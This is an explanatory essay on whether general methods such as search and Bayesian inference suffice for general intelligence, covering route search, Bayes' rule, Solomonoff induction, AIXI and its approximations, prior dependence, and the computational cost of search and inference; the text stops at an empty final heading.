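# Are general methods such as search and Bayesian inference enough for general intelligence?

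## What are search and Bayesian inference, and what would it mean for them to be enough?

Search and Bayesian inference are two long-established methods in artificial intelligence. Search tries out possible actions or solutions, usually in a model of the situation, and keeps the ones that work. Bayesian inference revises the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. Both are general methods, meaning the same procedure applies to many kinds of problem. Content is what a system has beyond such methods: facts, concepts, skills, rules of thumb and models of how particular things behave.

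Researchers disagree about how much of general intelligence comes from methods such as search and Bayesian inference and how much comes from what a system has learned. Some think that a compact core, meaning a short algorithm that is either one of these methods or something close to them, accounts for most of what makes a mind generally intelligent. Others think that capability lies mostly in the learned content. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem to go on improving without limit as computing power grows. People sometimes cite this claim in favour of general methods alone, but it is consistent with both views, because learning is how a system acquires content.

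### Search

*Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives a standard example of search in which a driver in the Romanian town of Arad has to catch a flight from Bucharest. Each town is a state, and driving along a road to the next town is an action. The program uses a map to look up which state each action leads to. It also needs a goal test, which checks whether the driver has reached Bucharest, and a measure to minimise, here the length of the route in kilometres.

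Three roads lead out of Arad: to Zerind (75 km), Timisoara (118 km) and Sibiu (140 km). The program lists these, then the roads that lead on from each of them, and so on. The possibilities branch like a tree with Arad at its root, so researchers call this tree search. One simple version always extends the shortest route it has so far, so it starts with Zerind, which lies in the wrong direction. Later it finds a way to Bucharest through Sibiu and Fagaras, 450 km long. It can't stop yet, because an unfinished route through Sibiu, Rimnicu Vilcea and Pitesti is only 317 km long so far and might turn out shorter. The last leg brings that route to 418 km, and no unfinished route can beat that.

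A heuristic reduces the wasted effort. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Heuristic Search*, define a heuristic function as a quickly computed estimate of the cost of the lowest-cost path from a given state to the goal. On a map, the straight-line distance to the goal can serve as the estimate. Sibiu is closer to Bucharest than Zerind or Timisoara is, so a program that adds this estimate to the distance already covered explores Sibiu first. Since no road is shorter than a straight line, the estimate is never higher than the actual remaining distance, and the program still finds the 418 km route.

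The same code can solve a sliding-tile puzzle. In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three tray with one gap. The states are now the 181,440 arrangements reachable from a given start, and the actions are the moves of the gap. *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, attributes this generality to the fact that search can begin with only a way to recognise a solution, without instructions for producing one.

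In the Romanian example, however, people supplied the map and the straight-line estimate, and chose towns as the states. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* points out that if the program had to plan in units like turning the steering wheel by one degree, it would probably never find its way out of the parking lot. Much of the disagreement is about where useful units and estimates come from when no programmer provides them.

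### Bayesian inference

Suppose a box holds 100 coins, of which 99 are fair and one has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it five times, and it lands heads every time. How likely is it to be the two-headed coin?

Before the tosses the probability is 1%. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes into account. The two-headed coin gives five heads with certainty, while a fair coin does so once in 32 attempts. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

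$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $E$ is the evidence, and $P(E)$ is the overall chance of seeing that evidence, summed over every hypothesis. For the coin this gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.01}{1 \times 0.01 + \tfrac{1}{32} \times 0.99} \approx 0.24$$

The result, about 24%, is the posterior, which is the probability after the evidence. Even after five heads in a row, the coin is still probably fair, because fair coins were so much more common to begin with. After ten heads the posterior is about 91%, but a single tail at any point brings it to zero.

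The contents of the box fixed the prior, but most problems provide nothing comparable. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give the example of a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. Both hypotheses fit the evidence perfectly, so only the prior can favor one over the other. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They make it exact by measuring simplicity as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis, and halving the prior for every extra bit.

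*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link that Legg and Hutter draw between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a foundation for it. Bayes' rule does not settle this disagreement, because it takes a list of hypotheses and a prior as inputs. If the list leaves out the possibility that a magician swaps the coin halfway through, no run of tosses will make the swap more probable.

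### Neural networks, and where a method might sit in them

Today's leading AI systems are built around neural networks, which learn a task without anyone writing down its rules. A network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function to the next units. Training usually begins with random weights. The training program gives the network an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word. The program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Programmers choose the arrangement of units and the training procedure, but whatever the network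 learns about grammar, chess or chemistry is stored in the weights.

Training a neural network looks rather like a search through possible settings of its weights, though *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, reports that people disagree about whether to call it one. Whether the trained network itself searches when it answers a question is a separate question.

A method is explicit when a system carries it out as identifiable steps over options or hypotheses that it represents. The route planner searches explicitly, so a programmer can pause it and print the routes it is comparing. A network trained on thousands of past journeys might name the same next town without comparing any routes. Its search would then be at most implicit, meaning that its answers look as though a search had produced them. *Searching for Search* gives a similar example from chess. A player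 could memorise a thick book of openings, or a much shorter program could work out the same moves by looking ahead. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell which method had produced them.

A method can be explicit whether it was built in or learned. Programmers at IBM wrote the tree search in Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so its search was built in. A network could in principle learn an equally explicit search in training. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* hypothesizes that evolution gives people the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and that people learn every other significant mental algorithm. If that is right, the general method underlying human intelligence is a learning procedure, and people acquire search and careful inference later.

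### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether a method is enough depends on what it is supposed to be enough for. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version an agent (anything that receives information and chooses actions) faces every environment that a computer program could describe, and each environment pays out reward:

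$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments get the most weight. By this measure, Deep Blue ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned reward after which observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess, while the learner earns a little reward in almost every environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score.

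Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, since a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. His example is a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each paired with a good action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data this would master any video game, and it would have almost no ability to handle anything unlike what it had stored. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Schematically, a system's score on a task is

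$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

averaged over a chosen range of tasks. "Priors" here means relevant information that the system had before training began, a broader sense than the prior in Bayes' rule. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither this starting information nor the simplest answer to the training examples supplies.

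The two definitions can rank the same system very differently. An agent could in principle act from an immense table that lists a good action for every history it could meet, up to some length, in the environments that carry most of the weight. Nobody could build such a table, but it exists as a mathematical object. With a large enough table, the agent would score arbitrarily close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure, which places no limits on an agent's inner workings. It would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because its priors are as large as they can be and leave it nothing to generalise.

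A system that learns new puzzles on small coloured grids from two or three examples, but can do nothing else, would score well on Chollet's measure within that range of tasks. It would score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure, which sums performance over all computable environments. People's abilities are also uneven, though less so. Chollet cites experiments in which people were good at finding short routes through a set of points, but did worse than one of the simplest known heuristics at finding the longest route. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and he rejects the idea of a single absolute scale.

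The definition of intelligence affects whether general methods seem to be enough. If intelligence is success by any means, stored content counts in full. If it is efficiency of learning, stored content counts against a system, and intelligence seems to lie in a general method. Chollet does not draw that conclusion, because he thinks people learn efficiently thanks to innate assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space. In his view, then, efficient learning itself depends on some content.

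### Four claims that people run together

The strongest claim is that a machine with a search procedure or Bayes' rule, a goal and enough computing power would become generally intelligent without being given any knowledge. A system would be evidence against this if it applied the method at great scale to a broad range of problems and made little progress until people added heuristics, useful units of description or training data. Deep Blue is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its builders set it up to play only chess. Its uselessness elsewhere reflects the narrowness of that problem at least as much as any limit of search.

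A more modest claim is that the method is the core of general intelligence but needs knowledge to work with. On this view, a mind contains a great deal of knowledge, which a compact core gathers and uses. One test is to remove the method and leave the knowledge in place. Performance on unfamiliar problems should then collapse, and if it barely changed, that would be evidence against the claim. It would also be evidence against the claim if systems became competent in each field only by training in that field, with nothing carried over from other fields.

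Other researchers expect training to produce the method inside a network, whether or not anyone intended it. They would be wrong about a particular network if it played chess or solved mazes using only what *Searching for Search* calls a "giant bag of heuristics", without comparing options. One sign of this would be that the network performs much worse on unfamiliar positions that require looking ahead. Another would be that altering the internal signals that seem to represent candidate moves makes no difference to the move it chooses. Failing to find a search is weaker evidence, because the network may represent its candidates in a form that the experimenter's tools cannot read.

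Finally, the method may only describe what any good reasoner does. A cyclist's balance obeys the laws of mechanics without the cyclist calculating anything, and a good forecaster's beliefs may follow Bayes' rule in the same way. Showing that a network's predictions agree with the rule supports this claim, but it doesn't show that the network performs inference step by step, let alone that inference would be enough without anything learned. Two findings would count against the claim. The description would be false if capable reasoners regularly departed from the Bayesian answers and performed no worse. The rule would be more than a description if researchers found that a capable system lists hypotheses and reweights them, and that its success depends on those steps. Researchers can only test for departures if they fix the prior beforehand, because almost any consistent pattern of beliefs fits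 Bayes' rule under some choice of prior.

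## Would perfect versions of these methods be generally intelligent?

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Bayesian inference and search, both with unlimited computing power. It gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It starts with no knowledge of its particular environment and learns about it only from experience. AIXI is probably the best argument that general methods are enough. The argument's weak points are the amount of computation AIXI needs and the choice of prior.

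### Solomonoff induction

AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method is Bayesian inference with the longest list of hypotheses that a computer could work with. It predicts a sequence of bits (0s and 1s), and every computer program counts as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from.

The method needs a programming language in which programs are themselves strings of bits. As in Legg and Hutter's version of Occam's razor, shorter programs count for more: a program of $\ell$ bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. As data arrive, the method drops every program whose output disagrees with them. The remaining programs then take a weighted vote on the next bit:

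$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad P(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

Here $x$ is the data so far, $b$ is a possible next bit, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Suppose the data are 010101. A 12-bit program might repeat "01" forever, while a 20-bit program might print 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^8 = 256$ times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the method would assign a probability of 256/257 to the next bit being 0. If the next bit were 1 instead, the shorter program would lose all its weight. An equivalent version of the method lets programs describe random processes such as coin tosses, and those programs lose weight gradually when they predict badly.

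This works well even when nobody knows the source of the sequence. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates it. That program starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and keeps all of it, because it never disagrees with the data. All programs together start with a weight of at most 1. Whenever the vote is wrong, the programs that drop out held at least half of the remaining weight. The total can halve only 1,000 times before falling below the weight of the correct program, so the method makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

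Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources in 1978. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, derive a version that amounts to this when there are no actions to choose:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x}\big(\mu(x \mid \text{past}) - M(x \mid \text{past})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\,\ln 2$$

The left side adds up, over all time, the expected squared gaps between the true probabilities $\mu$ and the predicted ones. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the source. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693. Since the total is finite even for an endless sequence, the errors eventually become negligible.

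The error bound measures how much data the method needs, but ignores the computation needed to find the program. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of plain text, yet there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, strings of that length, and a computer testing them in turn might have to go through most of them. A trillion computers that each tested a trillion programs a second, from the Big Bang until today, would get through about $4 \times 10^{41}$. Each additional bit in the program allows at most one more wrong prediction but doubles the length of the search.

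No computer could carry out the full calculation, because some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no procedure can identify all of them. A computer can only approximate the weights from below, by running more programs for longer.

The guarantee also weakens when a pattern covers only some of the data. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit copies the one before it. Solomonoff induction eventually learns to predict the copies, whatever the other bits are. But the general bound on its squared error for the copies grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, so it is useless when that program is 1,000 bits long. This problem arises only if the other bits follow no simple computable rule. If they were coin tosses, a short program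 could describe the whole sequence and the ordinary bound would apply. For patterns whose program runs within a fixed time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound that grows only polynomially.

### Adding planning: AIXI

A predictor only watches, while an agent also has to work out what its actions would lead to. AIXI does this by exhaustive search. At time $t$ it takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

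where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is how many steps ahead the agent plans. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum is Solomonoff induction. It adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs $q$ that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, given the actions it took, and then produce one particular imagined future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future.

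The alternating sums and maxima carry out the search. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum selects the agent's best action given what it has seen by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives a new observation and reward, and repeats the calculation.

Veness and colleagues tested their agent on a small problem called Tiger, which shows how the two parts work together. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and finding the gold earns 10. Listening loses 1 point, and the noise comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening loses 45 points on average. After one noise, opening the other door still loses 6.5 points on average. After two noises from the same side, the probability that the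 tiger is there rises to 97%, and opening the other door gains about 6.7 points on average. An agent that knows these rules therefore listens until it is sure enough to open a door. AIXI's formula has no separate term for exploration because the value of gathering information comes from the better actions it makes possible later.

AIXI would also have to discover the rules of the game, and its search grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. With 4 actions and 10 possible responses at each step, looking 20 steps ahead gives $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, possible futures, and AIXI would have to compute a separate sum over programs for each one.

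*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, explains in what sense AIXI is optimal. Other agents may do better in a particular environment, but none can expect a higher weighted average reward over all computable environments. This result is less informative than it sounds, because AIXI maximises the same weighted average that Legg and Hutter use as their measure of intelligence, so it gets the top score almost by definition. The error bound is more informative, because it limits how many mistakes AIXI makes in predicting the consequences of its actions.

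### Algorithms that a computer could run

Several methods related to AIXI could in principle run on a computer. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of length $\ell$ a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the running time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes the check. If the fastest suitable program has length $\ell$ and needs $t$ steps, including the check, Levin search takes at most about $2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017).

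Computer scientists call Levin search optimal because the factor $2^{\ell}$ is constant, however large the number is. This constant is about a million for a 20-bit program and about $10^{301}$ for a 1,000-bit program.

Hutter's algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids multiplying the whole running time by such a factor. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the program with the best time limit proven so far. On large enough problems, it takes only about five times as long as the fastest program for which such a proof exists. Chedid gives the terms that this estimate omits. One is the time it takes to calculate the time limit, multiplied by $40 \times 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ and $\ell(t_p)$ are the lengths of the program and of its time limit. Another is a fixed number of steps,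 at least of the order of $40 \times 2^{\ell(f)+1}$, where $\ell(f)$ is the length of the proof. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, that is more than $10^{302}$ steps.

AIXI*tl* applies a similar idea to agents. Its designer limits the length of programs to $l$ and the time they may take for each decision to $t$. As *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes, the algorithm first generates every string of a certain length and checks whether it is a valid proof that one of the programs never overestimates the reward it will get. At each step, AIXI*tl* runs the programs that passed this check and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. There are about $2^l$ programs within the length limit, so each decision can take around $2^l \cdot t$ steps, on top of the initial search through proofs.

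Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also improve the search itself. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its goal. When the searcher proves that rewriting some of the code would be useful, the machine makes the change, which may replace the searcher too. *Gödel Machines* claims that such rewrites can reduce the slowdowns hidden in the constants of earlier methods, provided a proof of the benefit exists. But until the first rewrite, the machine has only its original searcher, and nothing guarantees that a useful proof is short.

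*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. This is plausible only if people also have to prove that a change is useful before making it. In practice, programmers usually adopt a change because it does well in tests.

All these algorithms become practical if the right program or proof is short. One way to shorten it is to supply a language with building blocks suited to the problem, such as arithmetic routines for a problem about numbers. But whoever designs such a language puts content about the problem into it.

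### An approximation that worked on small problems

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation to AIXI. It considers only prediction suffix trees, simple models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, rather than all programs. In the tests, the trees went back between 32 and 96 bits. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, calculates the Bayesian average over all these trees without going through them one by one, and gives more weight to smaller trees. To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples simulated futures from the model and concentrates on the actions that have turned out well so far.

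The researchers ran the same algorithm on eight small problems, though they chose its memory length and how far ahead it planned separately for each one. The agent had to learn the rules from scratch, and it came close to the best possible performance on all eight. The table lists what this required for four of them.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per move | Search time per move |
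|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

In a much harder test, the agent played a version of the arcade game Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states, seeing only its immediate surroundings and a few hints about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

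Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tried each first action, followed it with random moves and compared the average results. This made little or no difference on most problems. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door. The tree search earned 3.97 points per step, while the simpler planner lost 0.97. The researchers suspect that success on their other tests depended more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

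In a preliminary experiment with the cheese maze, the agent learned to predict which actions its own search would choose, and used these predictions in place of random moves in its simulations. This improved its performance considerably for the same amount of search.

Bayesian inference and search can succeed from scratch on very different problems, as long as the problems are small. The agent uses Bayes' rule but leaves out most of the hypotheses, and Veness and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or sound. A faster computer would not be enough, because if an environment takes a large suffix tree to model, the agent also needs a prohibitive amount of experience to learn it. The agent would need a richer class of models, and someone would have to choose that class or find a way to learn it.

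### How much depends on the prior

Solomonoff induction measures the length of programs in a particular language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This has a limited effect on prediction. If a 500-bit interpreter lets one language run another's programs, then switching to the first language makes each program at most 500 bits longer, so the limit on wrong predictions rises by at most 500.

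AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor finds out the next bit regardless of what it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this difference to construct priors that ruin AIXI's behaviour.

Suppose a game gives 1 point for each correctly predicted bit, and a certain policy gets only a third of the bits right. An agent's prior puts 99% of its weight on a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no points ever again after the first deviation. The other 1% is spread over all computable environments in the usual way. The agent expects about a third of a point per bit from following the policy and at most a hundredth from doing anything else, so it follows the policy. While it does, the trap looks exactly like a normal environment, so the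 evidence never reduces the trap's 99% weight. The agent therefore keeps following the policy and does worse than an agent that guesses at random, which would get about half the bits right.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and a similar construction works for any policy a computer can carry out. They also construct an indifference prior, under which an agent with a limited lifetime has the same expected reward whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXI*tl* from acting at all.

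Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of language, because the language determines the prior that weights the environments. An AIXI agent with one prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Under some priors, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of language.

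One could object that these priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind them are unnatural, but it is harder to say what makes a language natural. One suggestion is to accept only languages that can be translated to and from a standard language with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter calculate that the language behind a dogmatic prior like the one above can run ordinary programs with an interpreter of only 7 bits. The interpreter for the other direction gets longer as the policy gets more complex, so this test does little to exclude priors that are dogmatic about simple policies. It also requires someone to choose the standard language.

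Researchers still disagree about how much the choice of reference machine matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) holds that once people agree on a suitable machine, the exact choice makes little difference. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists usually consider the choice insignificant because their theorems hold for every universal machine. Both positions make sense for prediction, but Leike and Hutter showed that no theorem of this kind exists for AIXI. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects even for prediction, arguing that a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, so no prior is truly universal.

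Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sooner or later test the dogma. But Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee good results in the long run may require actions that the agent expects to be extremely damaging, and some environments contain traps that no agent can leave.

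As a more practical answer, Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. The predictor's expectations would then come from the world instead of from an arbitrary choice of language. This may well solve the problem in practice, but only by adding content about the world to the general method.

### Do powerful predictors have to be complicated?

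AIXI's formula fits on one line, but in one sense no computable version can be nearly as short. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence that programs of up to $n$ bits can generate, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one. Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that such a predictor must itself be at least about $n$ bits long, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

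For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence of bits that the predictor gets entirely wrong. A program generates the sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a program of about 1,000 bits can generate. No program can run Solomonoff induction, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

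In the theorem, a predictor's complexity includes only the bits it has before it sees any data, so the theorem does not show that capable AI must consist of a large amount of learned material. Legg points out that for the hardest sequences, the extra complexity must be information that the predictor could not have learned by observing the sequence.

The same paper also contains a result that favours simplicity. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. After $n$ bits of data, this predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. It then takes its prediction from the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. By the 400th bit, the limit of $2^n$ steps exceeds estimates of how many computations the universe has ever performed, so the result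 covers any sequence that people are likely to meet. The predictor is useless in practice because after 400 bits it would need to run about $2^{401}$ programs for $2^{401}$ steps each.

Legg's results leave open the possibility of the compact core. They show that no short predictor can learn every computable sequence, but these include sequences that nothing in the universe could generate. A compact core would only have to learn realistic sequences, though it would have to learn them in a realistic time. Legg proposes limiting the computing time of both the predictor and the source, and asking how quickly the predictor learns. He expects that analysis to be much harder.

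He also shows that mathematics is of limited use in finding such predictors. Beyond a complexity he estimates at around 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that a given program learns every sequence up to that complexity, though such programs exist. This would be a problem for a Gödel machine, which changes its code only after finding a proof, but not for a designer who relies on experiments.

### Is the optimal agent the core of intelligence?

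Perfect chess is as easy to describe as AIXI. A short program could follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose a move that leads to the best result it can force. That program would beat any player if it ever finished, but it explains very little about how strong players choose their moves. The argument that inference and search are the core of intelligence because AIXI is optimal has the same weakness. Veness and colleagues treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour given unlimited computation. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which constrains every combustion engine but doesn't explain how to build one.

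Content would matter even for AIXI. After long experience in one environment, it would give most of its weight to programs that describe that environment in detail, and its skill would depend on them. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model, and that a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. AIXI supports the claim that a general method could acquire all the content it needs from experience, but it leaves open whether any method that is practical to compute could do the same.

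Recent theory also makes it less clear what the core would be. AIXI and the earlier universal agents all infer a model of their environment and plan with it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that predicts future reward without a model of the environment. It eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour if, roughly, the correct hypothesis is among those it considers (the "grain of truth" condition). Other work has fixed gaps in the original theory. AIXI is incomputable, so the computable environments it considers cannot include a world that contains it or agents like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that can reason about such worlds. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a wider range of goals.

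Genewein and colleagues argue that the theory gives some support to current ways of building AI. A good enough predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and training a very large network to predict text from the internet resembles Solomonoff induction with limited resources. Researchers have also trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. On this view, developers would then add planning and search to the predictor. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models.

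The report also says that brute-force search, the simplest form of these methods, fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems, even with more computing power. It attributes progress to more efficient search, through better priors, heuristics, simplified models and learned estimates of how good a position is.

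## Why do these methods become too expensive on real problems?

The exponential growth that makes AIXI's search impractical also affects ordinary problems such as chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If each player's turn counts as one move, there are $35^{10}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$, possible sequences of ten moves. A program that checks a billion sequences a second would take 32 days to go through them. Looking 20 moves ahead would take about 240 trillion years, and a computer 35 times as fast could search only one move further in the same time. Researchers call this growth a combinatorial explosion, and critics of AI emphasized it in the 1970s.

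### Cutting down the search

A program can find the best move without examining every sequence of moves. Suppose it has established that one move guarantees at least a draw, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move with checkmate. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because the opponent can choose checkmate. This technique, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as the full search.

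How many move sequences alpha-beta pruning skips depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the best moves always come first, the program still has to examine about $2 \times 35^5$, or $10^8$, sequences at a depth of ten. In random order the number is roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$, and in the worst order the program skips none. It can get a good order from a quick, shallower search or from knowledge about chess.

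A guide that picks out three promising moves in each position leaves $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, ten-move sequences. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, the guide can change the search's answer, because it may discard the right move. If it keeps the right move 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it keeps every right move in a ten-move sequence about 60% of the time. If it keeps the right move 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%.

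| Method | 10 moves ahead | 20 moves ahead | Time for 20 moves at a billion sequences a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ | 240 trillion years |
| Alpha-beta pruning, best order | about $5 \times 10^7$ | about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 32 days |
| Three moves per position | 59,049 | $3.5 \times 10^9$ | 3.5 seconds |

Many real problems offer far more options than chess. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 words. Alpha-beta pruning would not help a program choose among them, because there is no opponent. The program has to narrow the search almost entirely by knowing which words are worth considering.

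### The cost of inference

Suppose a medical program keeps track of 50 yes-or-no variables, such as diseases, symptoms and test results. A full joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination, so it contains $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, probabilities. Storing these would take about 9 petabytes. Nor could anyone estimate them from patient records, because almost all the combinations would never have occurred.

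A Bayesian network needs far fewer numbers because it records which variables directly influence which others. For example, smoking affects the chance of lung cancer, and lung cancer affects what an X-ray shows. If no variable has more than three direct influences, each variable needs at most eight numbers, one for every combination of its influences. A network of 50 variables then needs at most 400. This works only if most variables do not influence each other directly, and somebody has to know or discover which ones do.

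Even with so few numbers, answering a question can be slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for thousands of problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

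Inference in a Bayesian network is at least as hard as satisfiability, a logic puzzle that asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The puzzle can be turned into a network in which a coin toss sets each variable, and a final variable is true if all the conditions hold and false otherwise. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could calculate this probability could also solve the puzzle.

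Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, even if the estimate only has to be within a fixed error of less than 0.5. This is a loose requirement, since a program that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. In the puzzle network, a program that met it could estimate the probability that A is true given that the final variable is true. If A is true in every solution, the estimate must be above 0.5, and if A is false in every solution, it must be below 0.5. If there are solutions of both kinds, either value of A will work. The program could therefore use the estimate to set A, move on to B, and find a whole solution one variable at a time.

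### What a worst-case result leaves open

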